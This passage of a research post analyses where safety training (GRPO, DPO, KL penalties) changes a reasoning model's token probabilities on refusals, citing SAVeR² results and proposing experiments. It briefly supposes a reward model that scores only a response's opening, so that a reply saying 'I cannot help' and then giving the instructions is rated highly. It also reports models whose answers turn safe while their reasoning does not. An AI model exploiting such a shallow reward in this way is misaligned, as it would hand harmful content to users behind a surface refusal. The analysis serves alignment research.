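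*SAVeR²* reports sustained KL on safety prompts, which is consistent with the prediction, but its reward also scores the reasoning, and a reward that depends on the whole response should spread divergence anyway. The paper's plot averages over responses at each position, so if responses settled whether to refuse at different points, their separate peaks could average into a flat curve. The measured KL also includes divergence from a supervised warm-up on 100 prompts, which taught the model to assess the request, identify its intent, refuse and suggest an alternative. The KL coefficient was also so low that the penalty did little to discourage changes that added even a small amount of reward.

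The same paper has more informative results on a benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately. The table gives the percentage that passed for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model.

| Training | Safe answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 24.6 |
| GRPO with one score for a safe response | 98.8 | 27.3 |
| *SAVeR²* | 98.9 | 77.9 |

With a single safety score, GRPO made nearly all the answers safe but hardly improved the reasoning. *SAVeR²* also uses GRPO, but adds rewards for assessing the risk in the reasoning and for keeping the answer consistent with that assessment. The methods differ in other ways, including the warm-up, but removing only the reward for assessing risk lowered the combined score for reasoning and answers from 78.0 to 52.1. Much of the change in the reasoning therefore seems to depend on rewarding it.

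The GRPO result also fits the inconsistent model, because answers became safe without the reasoning improving much. Yin and colleagues found the late drop in this same model, but neither study measured where GRPO changed the model's token probabilities.

Fu and colleagues found an early peak in divergence for Qwen3-0.6B, which can also reason before it answers. This would count against the prediction if the peak fell within a chain of thought and the outcome was settled later. But high-divergence words such as "Sure" look more like the start of an answer.

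A better test would reward only the final answer. Researchers could stop the reference model at many points in its reasoning, sample many completions from each point, and record how often it refuses. This would show where its chance of refusing changes. The trained model should diverge from the reference model mainly at those points. If the trained model diverged mainly at the start of the reasoning while the chance of refusing changed only near the end, the prediction would be wrong.

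### When the opening reveals the preferred response

The predictions so far take the reward as given, but a reward model has to learn it from examples. Suppose all the responses in the training data that open with a refusal remain refusals, and people prefer them for harmful requests. A reward model could then fit the data perfectly by scoring only the opening. Such a model might give a high score to a response that says "I cannot help" and then provides the instructions.

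A language model trained on such a reward should diverge from the reference model mainly at the opening, even if the developers care about the whole response. This prediction follows from the preference data, which shape the reward. The KL penalty only discourages later changes that don't increase the reward.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) tested how much of a response is needed to learn a preference by training reward models and running DPO on preference data with responses cut to the first 40% to 50% of their tokens. These models did as well as models trained on full responses, or better. The signal was also concentrated early in responses written by people, so it does not come only from the way language models generate text. The authors acknowledge that they have no strong theory of why this happens.

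Half of a 300-token response is 150 tokens, far more than the opening words of a refusal. The result also does not prove that the later half carries no signal, since both halves may contain enough information to identify the better response. In that case, training on the later half alone would work too. A closer test for refusals would train on only the first five or ten tokens of each response in the safety data and compare the results with training on text from the end of the same responses.

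DPO allows a more direct test. If the preferred and rejected answers share an opening, its tokens have the same log-ratios in both. These cancel when DPO subtracts one sum from the other, so the loss does not directly train the opening. Training on pairs that differ only after token 50 should therefore move most of the divergence past that point. If the divergence were still concentrated in the opening, the cause would have to be shared weights or some other feature of training.
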